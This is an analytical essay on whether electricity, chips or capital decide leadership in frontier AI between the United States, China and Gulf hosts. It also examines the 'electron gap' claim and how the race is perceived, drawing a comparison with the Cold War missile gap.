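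Anton Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, doubts that most governments buying compute know what they want it for. He describes four useful goals:

- running AI for sensitive or urgent tasks, such as managing a power grid
- running all the AI that the country uses
- training specialised models, for example for the military
- training frontier models

These goals require different amounts of compute, and often different chips and levels of security. Leicht thinks that most countries are building without a plan for any of them, and that they risk ending up with capacity that is too small to matter and too expensive to rent out.

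He makes a partial exception for the Emirates, which seems to have a use for its compute. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export. Leicht wrote in 2025 that the country might become an "AI oil state", with about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply. He called this the absolute best case.

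The Emirates is well short of that path. Its data centres have a total capacity of 476 megawatts, and many of them do ordinary computing rather than AI. Even if all of that capacity powered AI chips as efficient as those at Abilene, it would support only about 600,000 H100-equivalents and make up less than 2 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025.

Leicht thought Saudi Arabia might also become a major host. Its counterpart to G42 is Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In November 2025 Humain got the same permission for 35,000 chips and said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. Humain named xAI as the first customer for a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts. Its latest expansion is only 84 megawatts, of which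 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that would run about 40,000 chips, a fifteenth of the planned total. Humain depends on American chips and customers just as G42 does, but its access is less favourable because the July rule that freed G42 from licences covers only the Emirates.

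Hosting gives a government less control when foreign companies own the models and most of the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a host doesn't automatically control what a company trains there, and that a model on a local server falls behind unless its owner keeps updating it. The Emirates could seize the chips, and Leicht suggests that a host might threaten to change sides in a severe US-China crisis. But the Emirates would then lose the next generation of chips, and probably the support of the United States, which helps defend them. Japan was in a similar position when it accepted the 1986 chip agreement.

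The United States has so far gained more influence over Emirati AI than the UAE has gained over American AI. The UAE has given up Chinese equipment and promised investment, and G42 may come under American control. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Gulf deals as a way for the United States to shape emerging international rules by building its safeguards into the infrastructure.

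The Emirates has received chips, military technology and closer ties with AI companies in return. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, which could give them a stake in the models as well as the buildings.

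A host that builds quickly can ask for more in return, because waiting is so expensive for developers. The Emirates saves them 20 months compared with Germany. But its strongest competitor is the United States, where most of its potential tenants already build. Before the war, a company that disliked Emirati terms could have built in Texas instead and given up about 3.5 percent of the project's value.

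## Which input decides who leads in frontier AI

No country has yet taken the lead in frontier AI by building faster, mainly because of chips. Before the war with Iran, a data centre in the Emirates was a slightly better investment than one in the United States, yet no Emirati company was close to leading. China builds power plants faster than any other country, but its best models still trail American ones. A country that builds quickly also needs chips to install, money to pay for them, and researchers who can turn computing power into better models.

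### A model of the scarcest input

A data centre needs chips, power and capital together, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The computing power a country can add in a year is therefore roughly the smallest of three amounts:

C = min(N, eP, K/c)

N is the number of H100-equivalents the country can obtain. P is the power it can supply to new AI data centres, in gigawatts, and e is the number of H100-equivalents that run on one gigawatt. K is the money available, and c is the cost of buying and housing one H100-equivalent. Rough estimates for 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents, look like this:

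| Country | Chips allow | Power allows | Capital allows | Result | Result with twice the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 26 | 31 | 24 | 24 |
| China | 1.3 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The American chip figure starts from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. That implies sales of about 13 million that year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, which suggests sales of about 33 million in 2026. The United States has received 72 percent of the total since 2022. The power figure comes from applying the Abilene site's efficiency to the 21 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects American developers to add. The capital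 figure comes from dividing the $740 billion the four largest technology companies planned to spend by Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt.

For China, the chip figure is Huawei's expected output plus an assumed 50% more from other designers and imports. The power figure is based on an assumed 10 gigawatts for AI, about a seventh of the average output of the wind and solar farms that China built in 2025, and on the Horinger site's lower efficiency. The capital figure is based on an assumed $150 billion, a quarter of what officials expect China to invest in major energy projects each year. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, three times as much as Stargate UAE, so money limits China more tightly than power does.

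The Emirati figures use the 500,000 chips a year that Washington and Abu Dhabi discussed, the 200 megawatts due in 2026, and an assumed $30 billion.

Doubling China's power supply adds nothing in this model, because the chips run out first. That conclusion is fairly safe, since China's chip supply would have to nearly quadruple to use even 10 gigawatts. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint, according to Feith, who argues for export controls in a Hudson Institute paper. These executives may also hope to persuade Washington to relax the controls.

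The three American figures are too close to show which input is scarcest, and an error of 10 percent could make power the scarcest. SemiAnalysis's 21 gigawatts is also a forecast of what developers will finish, not a limit on what they could build. The closeness is unsurprising because companies order chips, power and buildings to match one another.

More electric power would help the Emirates only as long as the US government allows chip exports there. If G42 lost its current approval or returned to its 2025 limit of 35,000 chips, chips would become its scarcest input too.

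A formula for one year also leaves out how countries respond to shortages. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a cycle in which growing demand exposes a shortage, the shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity arrives after a delay that differs for each input. A country with plenty of chips can therefore grow for some time and then run short of electricity or water. The model has no numbers yet, but it fits the United States, where companies secured chips first and are now looking for power.

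### What would make China's power count

Large chip imports would change China's result fastest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so importing three million H200s would raise China's chip limit from 1.3 million to 4.3 million. These and the domestic chips would together need 6 to 7 gigawatts, which China could supply. Money would then become the scarcest input. The domestic chips would use about $100 billion of the assumed $150 billion, leaving only around $16,000 for each H200 and its share of the building. But state banks could lend more, and provinces could prepare the sites. In that case, China's ability to build quickly would probably let it install the chips sooner than American companies could.

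Beijing has also held back imports of Nvidia chips, which protects demand for Chinese ones. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive said production would restart.

A breakthrough in Chinese memory or lithography would have a similar effect to imports, but more slowly. American companies could also run so short of power that their chips sit in warehouses.

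### Carnegie's ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare how much the same data centre would earn in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea, Australia and four European countries (Germany, France, Finland and the United Kingdom). They model the finances of a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia GB200 chips over twelve years, including the cost of chips, construction, cooling, on-site generators, electricity, staff and taxes. They assume that a chip earns $10 an hour at first and less as newer chips appear, that customers use 70 percent of the capacity, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. For each country, they average the results for a site that waits for a grid connection and one that starts on gas generators.

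An American site is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Changing one input at a time reduces that value as follows:

| Change at a 100-megawatt American site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

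Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the main version of the model, so it matters less than one might expect. Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting future income, which the model does at about 6 percent a year after inflation, so $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less. This estimate leaves out what a company loses if a rival releases a better AI model in the meantime, so a frontier developer would probably pay more than $550 million to avoid the delay.

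The Emirates and the United States lead the pre-war ranking, followed by Finland and Canada. India is fifth, and Germany is last. The ranking depends heavily on estimated construction times, since adding a year to the United States' time would drop it to fifth, and cutting a year from India's would lift it to second. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States. For instance, their estimate for sites on India's grid relies mainly on two projects by one company.

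The model also assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. The researchers found that rental prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips were within 10 percent of each other in most countries, but 23 percent higher in South Korea. In the model, 5 percent more revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value. If a South Korean site could charge 23 percent more, the gain would be several times its loss from starting 16 months after an American one.

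China is not among the ten countries, and the model could not easily include it because the researchers assume that every site can get Nvidia's chips at about the same price. That is roughly true of the ten but not of China. The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding where an American cloud company should build than for predicting which country will lead. A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train frontier models today.

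### Europe's gigafactories

Germany comes last mainly because a data centre there takes 42 months to open. A German site that differed from an American one only by opening 18 months later would be worth about 8 percent less.

The European Union's AI gigafactories show that state direction can also be slow. The EU has promised up to five of these data centres, with around 100,000 chips each. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, and the Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips. By December, when Abilene had about 100,000 chips running, the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later postponed. Construction had not begun on any gigafactory by June 2026. If a German gigafactory won approval at the end of 2026 and took 42 months to complete, it would open in mid-2030, four and a half years after Abilene reached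 the same number of chips.

European companies can buy Nvidia chips and have access to plenty of capital. Their main constraint is a shortage of sites with permits and power, so faster building would help Europe more than it would help China. France has cleared land permits for twelve sites in advance and chosen four others next to power stations. But the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power, and American sites keep growing while it catches up.

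### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI puts the United States' share since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, put the US share of high-end capacity at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Even if China's share were 20 percent, the US share would be more than three times as large.

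American companies also own much of the computing power in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A foreign government that gets data centres built quickly may therefore mostly add capacity for American companies. Very few other countries train leading models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in a database of notable models, though its chart leaves out models without an estimate.

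National totals can hide how much computing power any one developer has. The five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million for all Chinese companies combined. If Beijing could have pooled all of that in one laboratory, the laboratory would have had more than OpenAI.

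Pooling is probably the most promising way for a state to change who leads without making more chips, but it would be hard. More than a third of the 2.8 million was in rented data centres abroad, and the rest was spread among companies and provinces, on chips that need different software. The advantage would also have been brief, because OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year.

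### How far behind Chinese models are

If a model's quality depended only on computing power, and everyone's computing power tripled each year, a country with a seventh of the leader's total would reach the leader's current level in about 21 months. The measured lag is much shorter. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

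The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI uses many test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then compares the trend lines for the best American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test, had more than twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

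CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself put its lag at three to six months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can prepare for public tests, even without meaning to, and the best models all score near the top on the easier ones.

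Percentage gaps are therefore hard to interpret, because a gap of a few percent can still mean that one model completes difficult jobs and the other does not. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent.

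Estimates of the lag in months have problems too. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have identical scores. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether a Chinese model is compared with the American model scoring just above it or the one just below. Fitting trend lines, as CAISI does, is a reasonable compromise.

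The strongest evidence that China was catching up came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the parts of a program that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while those models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models averaged 20 successes.

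Both findings can be right, because a company with limited computing power may concentrate on coding, which customers pay for. The lag in cyber skills was shrinking before Kimi K3. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British testers found two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. All these tests cover models that outsiders can use, so they are weak evidence about the models companies keep for themselves. CFR suspects that the real gap may be widening.

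### How Chinese companies stay close

One explanation is algorithmic efficiency, or getting a better model from the same amount of computing. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes this as a response to scarcity. CAISI's results offer some support. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. But efficiency is unlikely to put China ahead for long, because when Chinese companies publish their methods, American companies can use them on far more chips.

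Chinese companies can also copy stronger models through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models in this way, according to Osmonbekov, who also cites analysts who think distillation is not the only explanation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats it as one of several ways around the chip controls, along with smuggling chips and using foreign ones remotely. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves. It can keep a follower close to the leader, but it only works once a stronger model exists.

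Rented computing power abroad may matter just as much. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before, yearly releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Building more power plants in China can't prevent this unless Moonshot can also get chips to replace the ones it rents.

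tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, such as distilled models and smuggled chips. This suggests that today's lag is a poor guide to how Chinese companies would do on their own. If they lost access to American models and chips, they would probably fall further behind. If American companies stood still, distillation would bring Chinese ones closer but would not carry them past.

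### Do small leads grow?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that leads compound, because a company with stronger models has better tools for building the next generation. Suppose the leader's models speed up its research by 50 percent and the follower's weaker models by 20 percent. In a year, the leader makes 18 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 14.4. An eight-month lag grows to 11.6 months, and the difference in research speed may grow too. If this is right, even a brief advantage in computing power could produce a lasting lead.

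The public record doesn't show such compounding so far, since the measured lag of Chinese models was stable or shrinking in the first half of 2026. Followers can use the leaders' published models in their own research, and distillation passes on some of the gains. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so producing ideas faster may only lengthen the queue for experiments. But a company that keeps its best models for internal use could pull ahead, and these tests wouldn't detect it. Compounding would also favour whoever has more chips now, so it is a poor reason to expect China's power plants to decide the outcome.

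### The case for power after 2028

China's electricity could become more important as power grows scarcer in the United States and China makes more memory chips. Spare capacity on the American grid is expected to run out by 2027, and the turbine maker GE Vernova has sold out its production through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres worldwide will need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. By then, China expects to have far more dependable power than its data centres need, and its memory makers should be producing much more. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so a country that starts building them only once it has the chips may wait several more years for electricity.

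American finance could also weaken. Epoch AI estimates that AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if total investment more than doubled every year. If private investors lost confidence, Chinese state banks could keep lending. Close ties to banks probably helped Japanese memory makers survive the 1985 slump in a similar way.

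Power alone is unlikely to end the American lead by 2030. If chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient annually, American developers would be adding about 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, even if they never add more than 21 gigawatts a year. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million. A power shortage would have to cut American construction by more than 80 percent to close that gap, and American companies could still build in Canada or the Gulf. Power could change who leads after 2030 if China also solves its chip problem, because the power plants it is building now will still be there.

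### The case for wide use

Leading in frontier AI may matter less than using AI widely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open models reinforce China's industrial dominance. Anyone can download, adapt and run these models. A factory that uses AI to find faulty parts gains little from this month's best model over one from eight months ago, and a cheap model it can adapt may suit it better.

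A developmental state's most relevant experience is in getting technology adopted. Officials can set targets for schools and hospitals, lend to factories that buy robots, and see within a year or two whether the equipment is in use. These efforts don't depend on making scientific discoveries on schedule, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did.

Eight months could still matter a great deal for some purposes. A military has little interest in average productivity if it can find and exploit software flaws before its rival patches them, and the cyber tests show large differences between the best models and the next best. Commercial use doesn't clearly favour China yet either. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, though low prices probably explain part of the gap.

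Wide use of AI also requires chips. China can partly avoid this limit abroad, where customers run its open models on their own hardware, often Nvidia's. At home, a programme to put AI in every factory and hospital would compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot for the same scarce chips.

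## The "electron gap" and how the race is perceived

OpenAI began using the phrase "electron gap" in September 2025 for China's lead over the United States in adding electricity supply. Within a few months, the heads of Nvidia and xAI predicted that China would win the AI race or overtake everyone in computing power, and both gave electricity as a main reason. Chinese companies remained short of chips, and their models stayed several months behind American ones. So far, the electron gap has affected expectations about the race more than its results.

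### From a tour of China to a White House submission

Politicians heard this argument before it was called the "electron gap". According to Yew and Wen, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, urged Congress in April 2025 to quickly secure energy "in all forms" so that the United States could stay ahead of China in AI. On 23 July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* contrasted China's rapidly growing grid with American energy capacity, which it described as stagnant since the 1970s. In fact, American generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980.

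The comparison became much better known on 14 August, when Roytburg reported on a tour of Chinese AI hubs by Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China. Ma found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", but added that she wasn't an energy expert. Much of the detail came from the consultant David Fishman, who thought that the United States couldn't compete with China on energy infrastructure for now. The headline suggested that "the race may already be over", although neither Ma nor Fishman claimed that China had won in AI.

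The article is right that China's electricity demand grows each year by about as much as Germany uses, but wrong that a single Chinese province matches India's whole electricity supply. India generates about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year, and the largest Chinese provinces each use about half that at most. Ma later wrote that the story was more nuanced than any one chart or quote suggested.

OpenAI named the "electron gap" a few weeks after the article, in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). The paper reports that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, more than eight gigawatts a week. It presents the race to build as a contest between political systems, in which authoritarian states order construction "by fiat" and democracies must prove that they can build as fast without losing accountability.

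On 27 October Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the argument to the White House's science office, which was collecting complaints about regulations that hinder AI, according to Axios (2025). He compared China's 429 gigawatts of new power capacity with 51 in the United States and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a public post by OpenAI that day, called electrons "the new oil".

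These are nameplate figures, and most of China's new capacity was wind and solar. OpenAI also seems to have confused two percentages. Its September paper gives 12 percent as the American share of global growth, and Lehane attaches the same 12 percent to the 51 gigawatts. But 51 is 12 percent of China's 429 gigawatts. If it were 12 percent of the global total, the whole world would have added less than China did. The error makes the United States look better, so it doesn't help OpenAI's case, but it suggests that few people were checking the numbers. Ma's summary of a Chinese analysis gives the same two figures for 2023.

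Lehane's requests covered much more than power plants. He wanted Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, grid equipment and data centres. He also asked for loans and grants for manufacturers, a strategic reserve of copper and other materials, and faster reviews under the clean air and water laws. More transformer factories would relieve a shortage, but a tax credit for data centres would mainly help companies such as OpenAI, which had committed to building 10 gigawatts of them.

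### Huang, Musk and the banks

On 5 November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that he complained about possible new AI rules in American states and about Chinese energy subsidies. Gizmodo quotes him as saying "Power is free", but the subsidies cut bills by at most half, and only for data centres that use Chinese chips. Nvidia then posted a milder statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America", according to TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'* (2025).

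Huang has long argued that American chip export controls are a failure. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had by then dropped to practically zero, which Tom's Hardware thinks probably prompted his remark. His warning supports a different policy from OpenAI's, because if cheap power helps Huawei win customers, selling Nvidia chips in China might seem like a remedy. But those sales would also give China the input it lacks most.

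In January 2026 Elon Musk said that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI computing power and would "figure out the chips", according to investingLive. He also suggested that China's electricity output could reach three times America's in 2026. China generated 2.4 times as much as America in 2025, so its output would have had to grow by about a quarter in a year, roughly five times as fast as Chinese officials expected demand to grow.

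At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, Musk predicted that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, "except for China", Bloomberg reports. He is right about China, but partly because it makes so few chips. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he described electricity output everywhere outside China as more or less flat. That was true of the United States before the AI boom, but not of India or the Gulf. Musk has a commercial interest in these issues because he builds data centres and sells solar panels and batteries. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that he recommended solar power as the main solution.

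Bank forecasts made the argument look more neutral. In November 2025 Goldman Sachs found eight of America's 13 regional grids at or below critical levels of spare capacity, according to Murtaugh. It also thought that China, with about a quarter of the world's data centre capacity, could soon catch up with America's 44 percent. Those shares cover all data centres, and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) reports that Goldman's Samantha Dart went further in January, saying that grid constraints might ultimately let China pull ahead in AI. Commodity analysts' knowledge of reserve margins gives them no special insight into who will train the best models.

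The reports also rest on fewer sources than their number suggests. Fishman's views appear in Fortune, Bloomberg and China Daily (2026), and China Daily also repeats a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 44 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

### What the claim changed in Washington

The main federal measures on power for AI began too early for the phrase "electron gap" to have caused them.

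| Official step | Date | Timing relative to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| National energy emergency | January 2025 | Eight months before OpenAI used the phrase |
| AI Action Plan and the order on data centres | 23 July 2025 | Three weeks before Roytburg's article |
| Energy Department's direction to FERC on large customers | October 2025 | A few days before Lehane's submission, which welcomed it |
| FERC's order to grid operators | June 2026 | After the campaign, but in response to the Energy Department |

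OpenAI may have had some influence before it coined the phrase. It published an infrastructure plan in November 2024 and sent the White House policy proposals in March 2025, four months before the Action Plan. But other technology companies were making similar arguments, so a resemblance between OpenAI's proposals and the plan is only weak evidence of its influence. OpenAI also did not get everything it might have wanted. When its finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government could guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied wanting guarantees for data centres.

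Officials and lobbyists have taken up the claim. The Washington Examiner's *Energy will win the AI arms race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling energy the "binding constraint", a term CSIS also uses. The National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby group, passed on a Wall Street Journal report to its members in *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*.

Some people also used the rivalry to argue for loosening AI rules, which has little to do with how quickly data centres get electricity. TRT World's *What's Trump's AI action plan* quotes Vice President JD Vance warning in July 2025 against "regulating ourselves to death" while China caught up. The Action Plan recommended withholding government funds from states with burdensome AI rules, according to Lai (2025), in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*.

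The comparison with China seems mostly to have strengthened the case for policies that American officials already wanted. Wind and solar made up four-fifths of the generating capacity that China added in 2025, yet President Trump has opposed them, and American developers have had projects cancelled or delayed. Michael Davidson, who studies both countries' energy policy, told Bloomberg that this was "shooting ourselves in the foot". An administration that cared mainly about closing the gap would presumably welcome these projects.

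The "electron gap" argument has not won over voters. Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026) notes that data centres became a heated issue in the November 2026 midterm elections because of worries about bills, water and the environment. Texas, one of the fastest states to build in, elected a governor who had vowed to freeze data centre construction, according to a headline beside Roytburg's article on Fortune's website.

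### How Chinese writers see it

Chinese state media have repeated American warnings about the electron gap with some enthusiasm. In a Global Times article, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, Li (2026) compares the race to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Li writes that electricity is the shortest stave for the United States and limits how fully the country can use its better chips and models. The reasoning is sound, but it also applies to China, whose main constraint is chips.

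Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Electricity Becomes 'Digital Oil' Powering Global AI* (2026) uses almost the same metaphor as OpenAI. It cites brokerage estimates that running Chinese models costs between a tenth and a sixth as much as running foreign ones, and attributes this advantage to cheap green power. But electricity prices probably explain very little of the difference. In Caixin's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China’s AI Edge* (2026), Hu Rong, who runs a research institute at China Southern Power Grid, estimates that processing a million tokens (small pieces of text) takes 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, paying Ulanqab's 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the American industrial average of 9.1 saves about one cent per million tokens at most, while American companies charge several dollars for a million tokens of output from their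 best models.

The economist Andy Xie (2026) argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* that AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel, so customers will choose on price and the country with the cheapest electricity will win. He may be right that models are becoming more alike. But he assumes that electricity is the main cost of AI services, when, according to the same figures, chips cost far more.

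Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in March 2026 that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) links this to China's ability to turn electricity into computing power, but the remarks it quotes from Liu are about how fast the industry is growing. At Hu's rate, that daily use would need only 0.6 to 1.8 gigawatts, a tiny part of China's electricity supply.

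Other Chinese experts are more cautious. Weijin Research, in the analysis that Ma reproduced, concludes that China's immediate problem is turning power into usable computing, not a lack of power. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, thought Musk's January forecast reflected his constraints in the United States more than a straightforward comparison of the two countries. Also in January, Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the best American ones within three to five years.

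Spending forecasts support the cautious view. A Reuters column in The Daily Star cites a forecast from the research firm Bernstein that Chinese companies will invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, less than Amazon's expected capital spending alone.

Within China, praise for the country's grid also reassures readers that export controls won't decide the race and helps cities attract investors. In August 2026, Hohhot and Ulanqab signed 13 computing projects worth 136.1 billion yuan ($20.3 billion). Americans who read in the Global Times that electricity is their country's weak point may take this as confirmation from a rival, although the claim came partly from American executives and banks.

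### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts fed a similar alarm in the United States. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 by 1961. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he did not want to reveal them.

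In February 1961, weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary told reporters that there was no missile gap. By September, officials had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later accounts put the true number at about four, while the United States had dozens.

The American buildup went ahead anyway. Kennedy had already asked Congress to speed up two missile programmes, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to offset its weakness, and by the end of the decade had about as many land-based missiles as the United States. It is hard to know how much of this the false alarm caused, because the US Air Force wanted a large missile force in any case.

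Unlike the missile gap, the electron gap is based on a real lead. Public figures on power plants show China far ahead by any measure, and critics dispute only what that means for AI. A missile is a threat once it is ready to launch, whereas a power plant adds nothing to AI without chips. The American reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer parallel, because it also started from a real Japanese lead, in memory chips, and assumed that the lead would carry over to AI.

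Overreacting would also do less damage this time, because the United States could use surplus power plants to supply homes and factories. However, customers might have to pay for the plants, and gas plants would add to emissions.

The missile gap is still a useful warning about forecasts. The 1958 estimate described what the Soviet Union could build if it chose to, but many people treated it as a prediction. Goldman's figure for China's spare capacity similarly describes how much equipment the country could power, not how much it will have. Interests also mattered in both cases. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force.

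### Is the alarm useful or self-fulfilling?

Those who take the alarm at face value can point to real delays. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that it is now "extremely common" for energy to determine how fast American AI developers can grow. Because power lines take so long to build, a government that waits until chips sit idle will act too late.

China's lead may also matter for supply chains. Carnegie Mellon University argues that Beijing sees its strength in energy manufacturing as a strategic asset that gives it leverage over them. An engineer told Yew and Wen that the United States already imports many of its transformers, including some from China. On this view, it doesn't matter much if OpenAI exaggerated, because the United States needs new power lines anyway, and a comparison with China may get one approved when a report on reserve margins would not.

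The opposing view is that talk of a race helps create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of one side winning it. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes people fearful and discourages open discussion of risks. It can also start a real race, in which developers have reason to cut corners on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend presenting AI as a shared project instead.

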